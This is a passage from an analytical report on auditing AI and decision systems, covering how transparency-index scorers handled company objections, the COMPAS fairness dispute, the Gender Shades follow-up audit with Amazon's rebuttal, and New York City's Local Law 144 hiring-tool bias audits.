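The scorers may have been right most of the time. They may also have been reluctant to overrule themselves, because the same team gave the scores and judged the objections. Bommasani and colleagues report that the objections often revealed misunderstandings about what an indicator meant or why a company had not earned a point. This supports the first explanation, but it is the team's own account. The team also used the objections to improve its definitions and written reasons, so the review had some value even when no score changed.

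They promised the companies that all correspondence would stay private and encouraged them to publish their own responses. Readers can see the final scores, sources and reasons, but not which scores a company contested or which arguments succeeded.

### Earning points during the review

For the second edition of their index, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) asked 19 developers to file reports on all 100 indicators, and 14 did. For the first edition, the researchers had searched the internet for the answers themselves, which was expensive and risked missing something.

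Companies and researchers now discussed the draft scores over several weeks, by email and video call. More importantly, the researchers dropped the rule that companies could cite only information that was already public, so a company that had missed a point could disclose the missing fact and ask for a new score. Each company then checked its final report and approved its release. The published reports also show useful disclosures that the researchers considered insufficient for a point.

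The mean score rose from 37 to 58. In their first reports and during the review, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which added 14.2 points to a mean that would otherwise have been about 44. The eight developers scored in both years gained 19 points on average, so the change in participating companies does not explain the rise. Their gains ranged from 1 point for OpenAI to 50 for AI21 Labs.

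A transparency index can reasonably credit a disclosure made during the review, because the company is more transparent once the information is public. The same rule would be misleading in most audits of decision systems. If a vendor repairs its hiring tool after reading the draft, future applicants benefit, but the tool has already rejected others. An auditor who allows such repairs before publication, as the pymetrics auditors did, should report both results, for example "impact ratio 0.71 in March, 0.84 after changes in May". If the report gave only the second figure, the applicants from March would not learn that they might have a complaint.

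### The 2025 review

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, scored 13 companies. The two scorers agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 scores, the highest rate so far. Companies had one week for a first response, and many then emailed back and forth with the researchers at length or met them online.

On average, each company clarified, corrected or otherwise updated its disclosures on 18.9 indicators. Scores rose by an average of 9.71 points, and AI21 Labs gained the most, with 19. The final mean was 40.69, so roughly a quarter of it came from the review, which readers could not tell from the final scores alone.

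The gain per indicator was also much larger than in 2023, at about one point for every two indicators instead of one for every seven. In 2023 a company could only argue that its score was wrong, but in 2025 it could also improve its disclosure, so the larger gain does not mean the scorers had become less accurate.

The scorers again judged the responses to their own work. A board of outside academics and other experts advises on the index's design and presentation, but the research team settled the scores. One of the lead researchers took a job at Google, one of the scored companies, in October 2025. According to Wan and colleagues, the team had finalised all scores by then, he had no further involvement, and a colleague reviewed his contributions. They were right to disclose this, but doubts about it would have been easier to answer if someone outside the team had ruled on the disputed scores.

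Only seven of the 23 companies the researchers contacted filed reports, half as many as in 2024. One company that declined said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy. The researchers wrote reports for six companies that had not filed, including Anthropic and Mistral, and sent them the draft scores as well.

### Why the scores are hard to compare between years

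The mean score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues describe this as a decline in transparency, but they had also rewritten most of the index. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were modified, split or merged versions of old ones, and nine stayed the same.

Some indicators became harder to satisfy. For example, a company could previously earn a point by describing several of its model's capabilities in general terms, but now had to list the capabilities it had specifically optimised for in the later stages of training. Other indicators became easier because the researchers asked for only the five largest data sources in a category instead of all of them, and a company could earn some points by stating that it lacked a figure and naming the supplier that had it. A company could therefore lose or gain points without changing what it disclosed.

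Who wrote the reports also changed. The seven companies that filed their own averaged about 54 points, while the six whose reports the researchers wrote averaged about 25. Secretive companies may be less likely to file a report, so authorship may not explain the whole gap. Still, Mistral filed its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its score fell by 37 points.

AI21 Labs provides some direct evidence of a decline. In 2024 it disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it did not disclose them for its new one. To measure the overall change, the researchers would need to score the same companies under both sets of indicators in the same year. An audit firm that revises its rubric should likewise score a few clients under both versions, or readers will take lower scores from a stricter rubric as a sign that the tools got worse.

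The 2025 edition appears to be the latest. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's results page, still presented it as the current edition in July 2026. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) have since published it in a journal, but the article contains no new round of scores.

### Narrower and wider rights of challenge

The World Benchmarking Alliance is a non-profit organisation that ranks large companies on their social and environmental conduct. According to its *Appeals process for the 2026 benchmark results*, companies saw draft assessments between July and November 2025 and could clarify or supplement their disclosures. After publication, they had four weeks to appeal, but only to correct two kinds of error: public information the Alliance had overlooked, or a score it had miscalculated under its own method. A company had to name the indicator, supply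 evidence and explain why it wanted a new score. The Alliance then decided whether the appeal was eligible and gave the company its reasons.

This order makes sense for audits. The client can add evidence while the report is still a draft, and an appeal after publication can correct mistakes without reopening everything. A company also cannot delay publication by appealing. But a wrong score may influence readers before the Alliance corrects it. The Alliance also decides appeals against its own work, as the transparency researchers do.

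Anyone, not only clients, may challenge a score in the AI Pluralism Index, submit evidence or propose a change to an indicator. The index, described in Mushkani (2025), *Measuring What Matters*, scores AI producers on how far the people affected by their systems can influence them. Volunteers review the challenges and pass disagreements to a council with members from research, civil society and industry. The logs of these decisions are public.

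The evidence must also be public, so that others can check it. Private assurances from a company do not count, and neither do documents behind a login or a confidentiality agreement. If a company's public claims conflict, the scorer uses the more conservative interpretation and records the discrepancy.

| | Transparency Index, 2023 | Transparency Index, 2025 | World Benchmarking Alliance appeals | AI Pluralism Index |
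|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may challenge? | The scored company | The scored company | The scored company | Anyone |
| On what grounds? | Public information contradicts the score | Errors, clarifications and new disclosures | Overlooked public information or miscalculation | Scores, evidence or the indicators themselves |
| By when? | Within two business weeks | First reply within one week | Within four weeks of publication | No stated deadline |
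| Who decides? | The research team | The research team | The Alliance | Volunteer reviewers, then a council |
| What is public? | Final scores, sources and reasons | Final reports and scores | Final scores; reasons for a decision go to the company | Scores, evidence and decision logs |

Mushkani also separates missing evidence from evidence of failure, which would help clients respond to a draft. Suppose a vendor meets five of ten criteria, fails two, and has sent no documents on the other three. Its score is 0.5 if missing evidence counts as failure, about 0.71 if the auditor leaves those three criteria out, and 0.8 if the vendor meets all three. If the draft included all three figures, the vendor would know how much the missing documents could change its score, and readers could later see how much the final score depended on them.

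The AI Pluralism Index is still a pilot, with scores for twelve producers and evidence on a median of only about 18% of the indicators. Mushkani does not report how many people have challenged a score or how the council ruled. An open procedure may attract few challenges, or more than volunteers can handle.

### What happens when only the client challenges

A company has good reason to report mistakes that lowered its score but little reason to report those that raised it. Challenges can therefore push scores up even if every challenge is honest and every decision is correct.

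Suppose a company truly satisfies 40 of 100 indicators, and the scorers make mistakes 5% of the time in both directions. On average, they wrongly deny 2 of the 40 points it deserves and wrongly award 3 of the 60 it does not, so the first score is 40 − 2 + 3 = 41. The company then finds and proves the two mistakes against it but does not mention the three in its favor.

| Stage | Deserved points awarded | Undeserved points awarded | Score |
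|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| First scoring | 38 | 3 | 41 |
| After the company's challenges | 40 | 3 | 43 |

The review reduced the number of wrong findings from five to three, but the total score ended up further from the correct one. Some errors had raised the score and others had lowered it, so they partly cancelled out, and the review corrected only errors in one direction.

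An error rate of 5% is plausible for a single scorer. The index's scorers disagreed on 10.6% of indicators in 2025, which is the rate expected if each independently made mistakes on about 5.6% of them. Discussion should remove most of those mistakes. The remaining ones are likely to be mistakes both scorers made, perhaps because the company's documents were misleading, and the company is the party least likely to point those out.

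One-sided challenges also distort comparisons. If two companies both deserve 40 and only one has staff to contest its scores, that company gets 43 and the other gets 41. A buyer might mistake the difference for better conduct when it reflects only the effort put into the review.

The size of the distortion depends on the company's true score. If scorers withhold 5% of the points a company deserves and award 5% of the points it doesn't, a company that deserves 80 out of 100 gets 77 at first and 81 after its challenges, which is closer to the true score. At these error rates, the review makes the total more accurate only for companies that deserve more than about 67 points. Below that, the total ends up further from the true score than it was at first, because the review restores missed points but leaves the undeserved ones in place.

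### The errors that review catches

Real scorers may score a company too low more often than too high, because an outsider who can't find a document will normally record that the company disclosed nothing. Wan and colleagues found evidence of this when they wrote reports for the six companies that had not filed and had an AI agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 4, search for the same information. On average, the agent found relevant material that people had missed on 13 indicators per company, while people found material that the agent had missed on eight. Some of the agent's other finds were irrelevant, so experts had to check everything it found. The researchers concluded that the main problem with their own reports was missed information.

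Suppose scorers wrongly deny 10% of the points a company deserves and wrongly award 2% of the points it doesn't. A company that deserves 40 points out of 100 would first get 36 + 1.2 = 37.2. After the auditor corrected the mistakes against it, it would have 41.2. The review would reduce the error in its score from 2.8 points to 1.2, even though nobody challenged the undeserved points. An auditor who works from an incomplete file therefore has a strong reason to let the client see the draft.

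The case for review is stronger still when a client must meet every criterion, as in Lam and colleagues' audit, where a 2% chance of error on each of the 14 criteria would wrongly fail one fully compliant client in four. Review would rescue all of those clients if they could correct every mistake against them. A client that truly fails one criterion passes only if the auditor misses that failure and the client survives the other 13 criteria, which has a probability of

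0.02 × 0.98¹³ ≈ 0.015.

If a review corrected every mistake made against the client, the share of clients with a single failure who pass would rise to 0.02, which is only about one more in every 200. This calculation assumes that the auditor makes independent mistakes and rejects every bad objection, but an auditor who wants the next contract may accept some.

A right to reply also protects the client from losing business over a simple error, such as a wrong digit in an impact ratio. The auditor should preserve that right and fix the other half of the problem.

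### Making challenges less one-sided

The simplest remedy is for the auditor to recheck the points that nobody contested. In the example with a final score of 43, the auditor would have to recheck all 43 points to be sure of finding the three undeserved ones. A random sample of 15 would have about a 73% chance of including at least one, and would give a rough idea of how common such mistakes were. The recheck should be done by someone who did not give the original scores and does not know how the first scorers voted. It would also make sense to start with points on which the two original scorers first disagreed and then settled in the company's favour.

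The transparency researchers did some of this in 2023, when they rechecked all scores, sources and reasons after hearing from the companies. In 2025 they also changed a few scores during the review to apply the indicators consistently across companies. The actual index is therefore less one-sided than the worked example, but the researchers do not report how many points these checks removed. If they published the number of increases and decreases separately, readers could judge how well the checks worked.

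Rechecking every score would add little to the cost of an audit with 14 criteria. The auditor could ask a colleague to look for the best reason to reverse each pass, just as the client looks for the best reason to reverse each failure. AI agents may make this search cheaper for longer rubrics, but an expert would still have to judge what they found.

Another remedy is to let outsiders challenge scores that are too high. A rival vendor, a former employee or an applicants' group may know that a company's description of its tool is wrong. To discourage careless complaints, the auditor could apply the World Benchmarking Alliance's requirements to everyone: name the criterion, supply evidence and explain the request. Rivals and clients both have commercial motives, but the auditor can judge their evidence by the same standard.

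Outside challenges work best when the evidence is public, as it is for the AI Pluralism Index. An applicants' group cannot show that an auditor misread a vendor's confidential records if it has never seen them. For a hiring tool, the auditor could appoint a second reviewer with access to the full file, whose only task would be to argue against the passing scores. It would be better if a regulator chose the reviewer, who would then not depend on the audit firm for work.

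Publishing the exchange would let readers check how the auditor handled each objection, including whether it accepted a vague promise from a large client but demanded documents from a small one. However, companies may speak less freely and send fewer internal records if the full exchange will be published. Wan and colleagues say that repeated private contact increased trust between the researchers and the companies, although the number of companies filing reports fell by half.

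A short change log would keep most of the benefit without exposing confidential material. For each changed finding, it could list the draft result, the client's reason for objecting, the type of evidence, the final result and the auditor's reason. An entry for the hiring tool might read: "Draft: not met. The client supplied minutes of two committee meetings held before the audit. Final: met." If the minutes came from a meeting held after the draft, the auditor should note that in the log. The log should also include rejected objections, since a reader who sees only the successful ones cannot tell how readily the auditor accepts objections.

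## What happens when the company disputes the measure itself?

A company can accept every figure in an audit and still reject the conclusion because it thinks the auditor measured the wrong thing. Two uninvited audits led to unusually well-documented disputes of this kind. In 2016 ProPublica examined the COMPAS risk score, and in 2018 and 2019 researchers tested commercial software that analyses faces. The figures from both audits describe the products as they were in those years.

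### The dispute over COMPAS

Broward County in Florida used COMPAS mainly to help decide whether to release defendants before trial. A defendant answered a questionnaire, and the software produced a score from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 counted as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the reporters got the scores of 18,610 people through a public records request to the county sheriff, not from Northpointe, the software's vendor. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth, and counted any new arrest within two years as reoffending. The main comparison covered the 7,214 people with two full years of records. The reporters treated any score above "low" as a flag.

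| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| Not flagged, among those who reoffended (false negative rate) | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| Reoffended, among those flagged (positive predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its charge of racial bias largely on the false positive rates. COMPAS had flagged 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, but only 349 of the 1,488 white ones.

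Northpointe's reply, by Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan (2016), used a different measure. They argued that flagged defendants should be equally likely to reoffend whatever their race, a condition called predictive parity. COMPAS roughly met this condition, with rates of 63% and 59% in ProPublica's own figures.

A defendant who will not reoffend wants to know the chance of being flagged anyway, which is the false positive rate. A judge looking at a flagged defendant wants the positive predictive value instead, the chance that this person will reoffend.

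### Why more data could not settle it

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides were demanding things that COMPAS could not provide together. The argument rests on an identity that holds for any tool that sorts people into two categories:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

- **p** is the base rate, or the share of the group that reoffends.
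- **PPV**, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- **FNR**, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag.
- **FPR**, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags.

The identity follows from counting flags. Correct flags make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false ones, so multiplying these two quantities gives the false flags as a share of the group. Dividing by 1 − p, the share of people who do not reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

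Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. The groups differ only in their reoffending rates, which are 50% in Group A and 30% in Group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags (60% of reoffenders) | 300 | 180 |
| All flags (correct flags ÷ 0.6) | 500 | 300 |
| False flags | 200 | 120 |
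| Non-reoffenders | 500 | 700 |
| **False positive rate** | **0.40** | **about 0.17** |

Among people who will not reoffend, those in Group A are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in Group B, although a flag is equally reliable in both groups. Collecting records on more people would not remove the difference.

A designer could equalise the false positive rates, but only by making the groups differ on another measure. If the tool still missed 40% of reoffenders in each group, lowering Group A's false positive rate to 17% would require 78% of Group A's flags to be correct, so a flag would be stronger evidence of reoffending in Group A than in Group B. If the designer instead kept the share of correct flags (the PPV) at 0.6 in both groups, the tool would have to miss about 74% of Group A's reoffenders.

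In the Broward data, the base rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Chouldechova found that COMPAS approximately satisfied predictive parity at cut-offs of 4 or higher, but that error rates differed between the groups at every cut-off. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) concludes more generally that no tool can satisfy every kind of fairness at once, except in trivial cases such as a tool that never makes a mistake.

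Both sides also used arrests to measure reoffending. If police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates reflects policing. Predictive parity would then show only that the score predicts arrests equally well for both groups. ProPublica quotes Canadian researchers who raised a similar possibility about another risk score, but it could not test this in its own audit.

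### Justifying the measure before scoring

The identity does not make the two measures equally suitable for every purpose. Chouldechova analyses a simple policy in which a flag brings a longer penalty. If flagged defendants served 12 months and the others served 2, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve on average

(12 − 2) × (0.4485 − 0.2345) ≈ 2.1 months

longer than white defendants who would not reoffend. That is a strong reason to care about false positive rates when a flag leads to detention. If the county instead used the score to offer drug treatment or help finding work, a false flag would do less harm, and an auditor might worry more about the people whom the tool missed.

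ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* did not settle the question either. It denied that ProPublica had ignored base rates, citing a regression in which Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants with similar ages, records and later conduct. It also calculated that a flag raised the odds of reoffending by a factor of 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white ones, and concluded that a flagged white defendant was more likely to reoffend than a flagged Black one. That conclusion contradicts ProPublica's own table, in which 59% of flagged white defendants and 63% of flagged Black defendants reoffended. The flag raised the odds more for white defendants, but from a lower starting point.

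An auditor should justify the measure in the rubric before scoring. The rubric should state what decision the score affects, whom each kind of mistake harms and how large a gap counts as a failure. It should also name the main rival measure and require the auditor to report the result on that measure too. If Northpointe and ProPublica had worked out such a rubric in 2015, they might still have disagreed about what to put in it, but neither could have chosen a measure after seeing which one helped its case.

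Fixing the measure in advance is not enough if nobody justifies the choice. The auditors of pymetrics agreed beforehand not to question the four-fifths rule, which avoided a dispute with the company but left critics free to challenge the rule later.

### A follow-up audit of face analysis

The researchers could measure what companies did after the bad publicity from the face-analysis audit. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The test set contained more than 1,200 images, according to MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin type bias in commercial artificial intelligence systems*.

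*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 on new versions of the three products, from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii. It also tested products from Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos, neither of which the original audit had named. The table compares its results with those from May 2017.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
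|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies improved most on the group on which they had performed worst. IBM released its new version 66 days after receiving the results, and the others took about 190 days. IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when announcing their updates, so it very likely influenced them.

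But the design cannot show how large the effect was. Without 2017 results for Amazon and Kairos, nobody can tell whether they had also improved, perhaps from an even worse start. The researchers did not choose at random which companies to name, and face analysis was improving quickly across the industry. Amazon announced a significant update in November 2018, although the first audit had not named it. A stronger study would have tested all five products before and after the publicity and compared the changes.

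The named companies could in principle have trained their software on the test images, but the researchers had not shared these with them or the public. The companies knew from the paper what kind of photographs the test used, so their software might have improved less on other faces.

### Amazon's objections

Amazon replied in January 2019. *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, by an executive at its cloud business, AWS, calls the research misleading. Rekognition is Amazon's face-analysis product, which some police forces used to look for suspects.

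One objection was that the researchers had tested the wrong task. Facial analysis guesses attributes such as gender, while facial recognition matches a face to a particular person. *Note to Press* (2019), from the American technology think tank ITIF, also complained that nearly all the press coverage confused the two. The distinction is valid, and a 31% error rate in guessing gender does not mean that police will identify the wrong person 31% of the time. But Amazon sold gender classification too, so the objection limits what readers can conclude from the result without refuting it. Buolamwini replied that police can use a guess about gender to narrow a search (Biometric Update, *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*).

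Later in 2019, the US standards agency NIST tested 189 facial recognition algorithms. In one-to-one matching, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. The results suggest that the concern about recognition was reasonable, but they don't show whether it applied to Amazon's Rekognition, which the company had said nobody could download to test outside its servers.

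Amazon also complained that the researchers had not disclosed their confidence threshold. Rekognition gives each answer a confidence score, and Amazon recommended that police ignore matches below 99%. This is the most useful of its objections because the threshold can greatly change the result. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, counting only answers above 99% confidence, while the researchers counted every answer and measured 16.97%.

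Both figures can be correct. If the software labels 100 photographs and gets 17 wrong, its error rate is 17%. At a strict threshold it might answer only 60 and get 2 wrong, which lowers the error rate to 3.3% but leaves 40 people without an answer. If most of those 40 people belong to one group, the threshold has hidden the disparity instead of removing it. An auditor should therefore report both error rates and the share of each group that the threshold excludes.

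The right threshold also depends on how customers use the system. A sheriff's office that used Rekognition said, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold," according to Biometric Update. The office later explained that it treated matches only as leads and that officers made the decisions. An audit at 99% would have followed Amazon's recommendation but would not have reflected how this office used the system.

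Amazon also objected that the researchers had tested an outdated version. The August test came before Amazon's November update, so a retest would have been fair. But Buolamwini pointed out that some customers may have stayed on the older version and that Amazon had not disclosed how many had switched. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), on language models that run on a provider's servers, discusses proposals for repeat audits and a log of every change that affects a system's fairness. With such a log, a company and an auditor could agree on which version each result describes.

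Finally, Amazon cited its own tests. It had classified the gender of more than 12,000 people and found no significant difference in accuracy across six ethnic groups. In a separate recognition test against a million faces, it found no false matches at 99% confidence. But the post gives no error rate for each combination of gender and skin type, which was the subject of the audit, and does not report how many true matches the 99% threshold missed. Amazon also complained that it could not reproduce the researchers' results, but readers could not repeat its internal test either.

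About 45 AI researchers later signed an open letter urging Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police, as Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon's Rekognition* reports. In June 2020 Amazon announced that it would pause police use for at least a year. The announcement followed large US protests for racial equity, so the audit was at most one of several causes.

### Which audits lead to change?

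Birhane and colleagues looked for the consequences of audits by seven kinds of auditor and judged that journalists had the most impact. Audits by the news organisations ProPublica and The Markup contributed to regulatory action, including a settlement in which the US Justice Department required Facebook to stop using an audience-selection tool for housing advertisements. Officials also abandoned an algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients when allocating liver transplants.

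Campaigners and lawyers often got results through the courts. In Idaho, the American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction against welfare cuts that an algorithm had set for people with developmental disabilities. The British legal group Foxglove helped reverse the use of an algorithm that graded school exams and halt another that sorted visa applications. These groups were challenging a particular decision, and they had clients it had harmed and a court that could stop it.

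Academic audits less often led to a visible change. Among the audits of products, models and algorithms, 32.5% of abstracts mentioned some form of "bias" but only 14% mentioned "accountability". Birhane and colleagues argue that an audit's choice of target, goals and demands often matters more than the details of the test. Naming a company and asking it for something specific makes a response more likely. They cite ORCAA's review of HireVue as too general to support any specific demand. HireVue stopped using facial analysis only after a privacy group filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission.

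This evidence is more useful for suggesting what helps than for estimating how often it works. Birhane and colleagues compared a large sample of academic studies with a few of the most prominent newsrooms and campaign groups, which are prominent partly because they succeeded. A fair comparison would also include newspaper investigations that were ignored. The study also counted effects as loose as prompting media coverage.

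More recent work describes further cases but doesn't give a success rate. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes how Twitter stopped using an image-cropping algorithm for most previews after users noticed that it often favoured white faces over Black ones. It also covers the Dutch agency DUO, which used a simple algorithm from 2012 to 2023 to decide which student grants to check. Outside auditors found that the algorithm discriminated, and the people affected got redress. DUO had given the auditors the data and documents they needed, so the case is better evidence for audits done with an organisation's cooperation than for uninvited ones.

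### Working without access

Because the audits were uninvited, ProPublica could reject Northpointe's preferred measure, and Raji and Buolamwini could reject Amazon's preferred threshold. But being uninvited also limited their access. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reports that Northpointe described the basics of its formula but withheld the specific calculations as proprietary, so ProPublica could show that the error rates differed but could not trace the difference to particular inputs.

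Uninvited auditors can sometimes get data through channels the company does not control. ProPublica relied on Florida's strong open-records laws, which applied because a public agency held the scores. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), an audit of Uber's pay and pricing, used individuals' legal right to request data about themselves. An employer's hiring records are seldom public, and a rejected applicant's own file would not show how the tool treated other applicants.

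Having some of the code does not solve the problem. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) examines the social network from outside with only part of its codebase, and lists the questions it could not answer because code or settings were missing. Other uninvited auditors should include a similar list, because it shows readers which objections the company could resolve by releasing more. The list also helps when results are hard to reproduce or soon go out of date, which *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising on TikTok, acknowledges can happen in this kind of research.

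### When an objection helps and when it delays

Diakopoulos argues that a company finds it harder to contest its responsibility when it cannot fault the auditor's methods. This holds for errors in the audit, but the COMPAS case shows that a company can dispute the choice of measure even when the calculations are correct. An objection improves an audit when it identifies something the auditor can check or change and the company accepts that the result may go against it.

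Northpointe's complaint about the cut-off passes the first part of this test. It argued that ProPublica had inflated the false positive rates by combining medium and high scores. When ProPublica counted only high scores, Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as white ones to be flagged, compared with about twice as likely under the combined count. Testing the objection therefore strengthened the finding. Northpointe also found overlapping dates in the records of four defendants out of 10,985. ProPublica admitted the mistake and said that removing those four defendants would not change the results.

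*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later reported a more serious error in how ProPublica had built its two-year dataset, which raised the apparent rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error also affected the positive predictive values, on which Northpointe relied, but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. An outsider could find it because ProPublica had published the data. It was not among the objections that ProPublica listed and answered, which is a good reason for auditors not to rely on the company to catch their mistakes.

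A company can also cause the confusion it complains about. In 2018 other researchers wrote in *Science Advances* that COMPAS used 137 inputs. Northpointe, by then trading as equivant, replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of those items were not used to predict risk. The correction is legitimate, but publishing a list of the inputs would have prevented the mistake.

When only the company can supply the missing facts and it refuses, its objection mainly causes delay. If Amazon wanted a test at 99% confidence, it could have released each group's error rates and number of excluded faces at that threshold. If a vendor says an auditor should have used another measure, it should explain why that measure suits the decision and publish the results on both.

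A deadline also helps. The Gender Shades researchers sent their findings to the three companies on 19 December 2017, without telling any of them who the others were, and the results became public on 9 February 2018. The companies had seven weeks to object or repair their products, but could not stop publication. IBM used the time to produce results for an updated version, which Buolamwini presented alongside the original results.

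## What did New York City's compulsory bias audits show?

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to have certain hiring tools audited for bias every year and to publish a summary of the results. It was the first law of its kind for commercial software. The law prescribes how bias is measured, so employers cannot avoid an unwelcome result by choosing another measure, and a city agency can fine those that skip the audit. But researchers who searched for the audits found very few, and many of those provide little information about how an employer's tool treats its applicants.

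### What the law requires

Local Law 144 became law in December 2021. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which mainly polices shops and employers, enforces it. The law took effect on 1 January 2023, and enforcement began on 5 July, according to the department's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*.

An employer or employment agency may not use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool and which characteristics the tool assesses. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) adds that the notice must say candidates can request an alternative selection process or a reasonable accommodation. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

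The city's rules disqualify an auditor who helped use, develop or distribute the tool. They also disqualify anyone who works for the employer or vendor during the audit, or who has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The client can still choose the auditor and pay the fee.

If the tool selects applicants or sorts them into categories, the auditor must report each group's selection rate. If it scores applicants, the auditor must report each group's scoring rate, which is the share that scored above the overall median. In both cases the auditor must also calculate impact ratios. The groups are the two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and the combinations of sex and race. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

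The scoring rate can hide a disparity because few employers interview everyone above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a test, and 50 of each score above the median. Both groups have a scoring rate of 50%, so the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, 15 men and 5 women, the women are interviewed at a third of the men's rate. Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring disparities at every point in the range of scores.

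Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking that law. A separate body, the city's Commission on Human Rights, enforces the ban on discrimination. BABL AI's audit, which uses fourteen criteria, ends in a pass or a fail, but the firm added that verdict itself.

### How the rules narrowed the law

The law covers tools that use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The department had to decide what "substantially assist" means. CIO Dive reports that it proposed rules in September 2022, held a hearing in November, revised the rules in December and held another hearing in January. Comments from the second hearing led to further changes in the final version.

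Under the final rules, a tool falls within the law only if the employer does at least one of three things:

- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached by other means, including human judgement.

An employer needs an audit if it gives a tool's score a weight of 40% and experience and education 30% each, but not if it weights all three equally and never lets the score overrule another conclusion. An applicant with a low score may have much the same chance under either weighting, and outsiders cannot see the weights.

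According to research that Gerchick and colleagues summarise, industry lobbying shaped this definition and contributed to the law's omission of age, disability and pregnancy. Employers had a reasonable case for some limit, since "data analytics" could describe a spreadsheet that adds up years of experience. But the department could have based the limit on something outsiders can observe, such as whether the software ranks applicants or rejects them automatically.

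The department was also poorly prepared to write the rules. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), its head at the time told the City Council that the department had no expertise in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new resources for the job. Mayuga called the bias audit "a novel and, at the time, undefined concept". The department consulted the city's technology office and held round tables with auditors, business groups and civil rights advocates.

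### Why a missing audit proves little

Few audit reports appeared. Soon after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black found only five companies with public results, even with tips from lawyers and auditors (*NYC AI Audit Law*).

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched 391 employers' websites as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Employers had put these documents in different parts of their websites, so applicants would have struggled to find them.

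The search doesn't show whether the other 373 employers broke the law. An employer with no report may not use such a tool, or may give it too little weight for the rules to apply. It may have stopped using a tool after a bad result, or it may be using a covered tool illegally. Outsiders cannot tell these four cases apart, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

Null compliance also makes the published results hard to interpret. An employer that gets a poor result in private can drop the tool, or reduce its weight in hiring decisions until the law no longer applies, and publish nothing. Employers that publish may therefore have better results than the rest.

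Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, spending hundreds of hours, and found 44 reports from 31 organisations, some of them vendors. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, while more than 98% use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. But tracking software does not always rank people, and some of these companies may not use a covered tool in New York. The law also covers promotion, but the researchers found no audit devoted to it.

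### What the published ratios show

Wright and colleagues collected 386 impact ratios, and 96% were above 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. Gerchick and colleagues counted audits instead of ratios and report that 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8, which sounds much worse.

The two findings are compatible because each audit contains many ratios. If an audit had 20 ratios, and each independently had a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, the chance of at least one low ratio would be

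1 − 0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.56.

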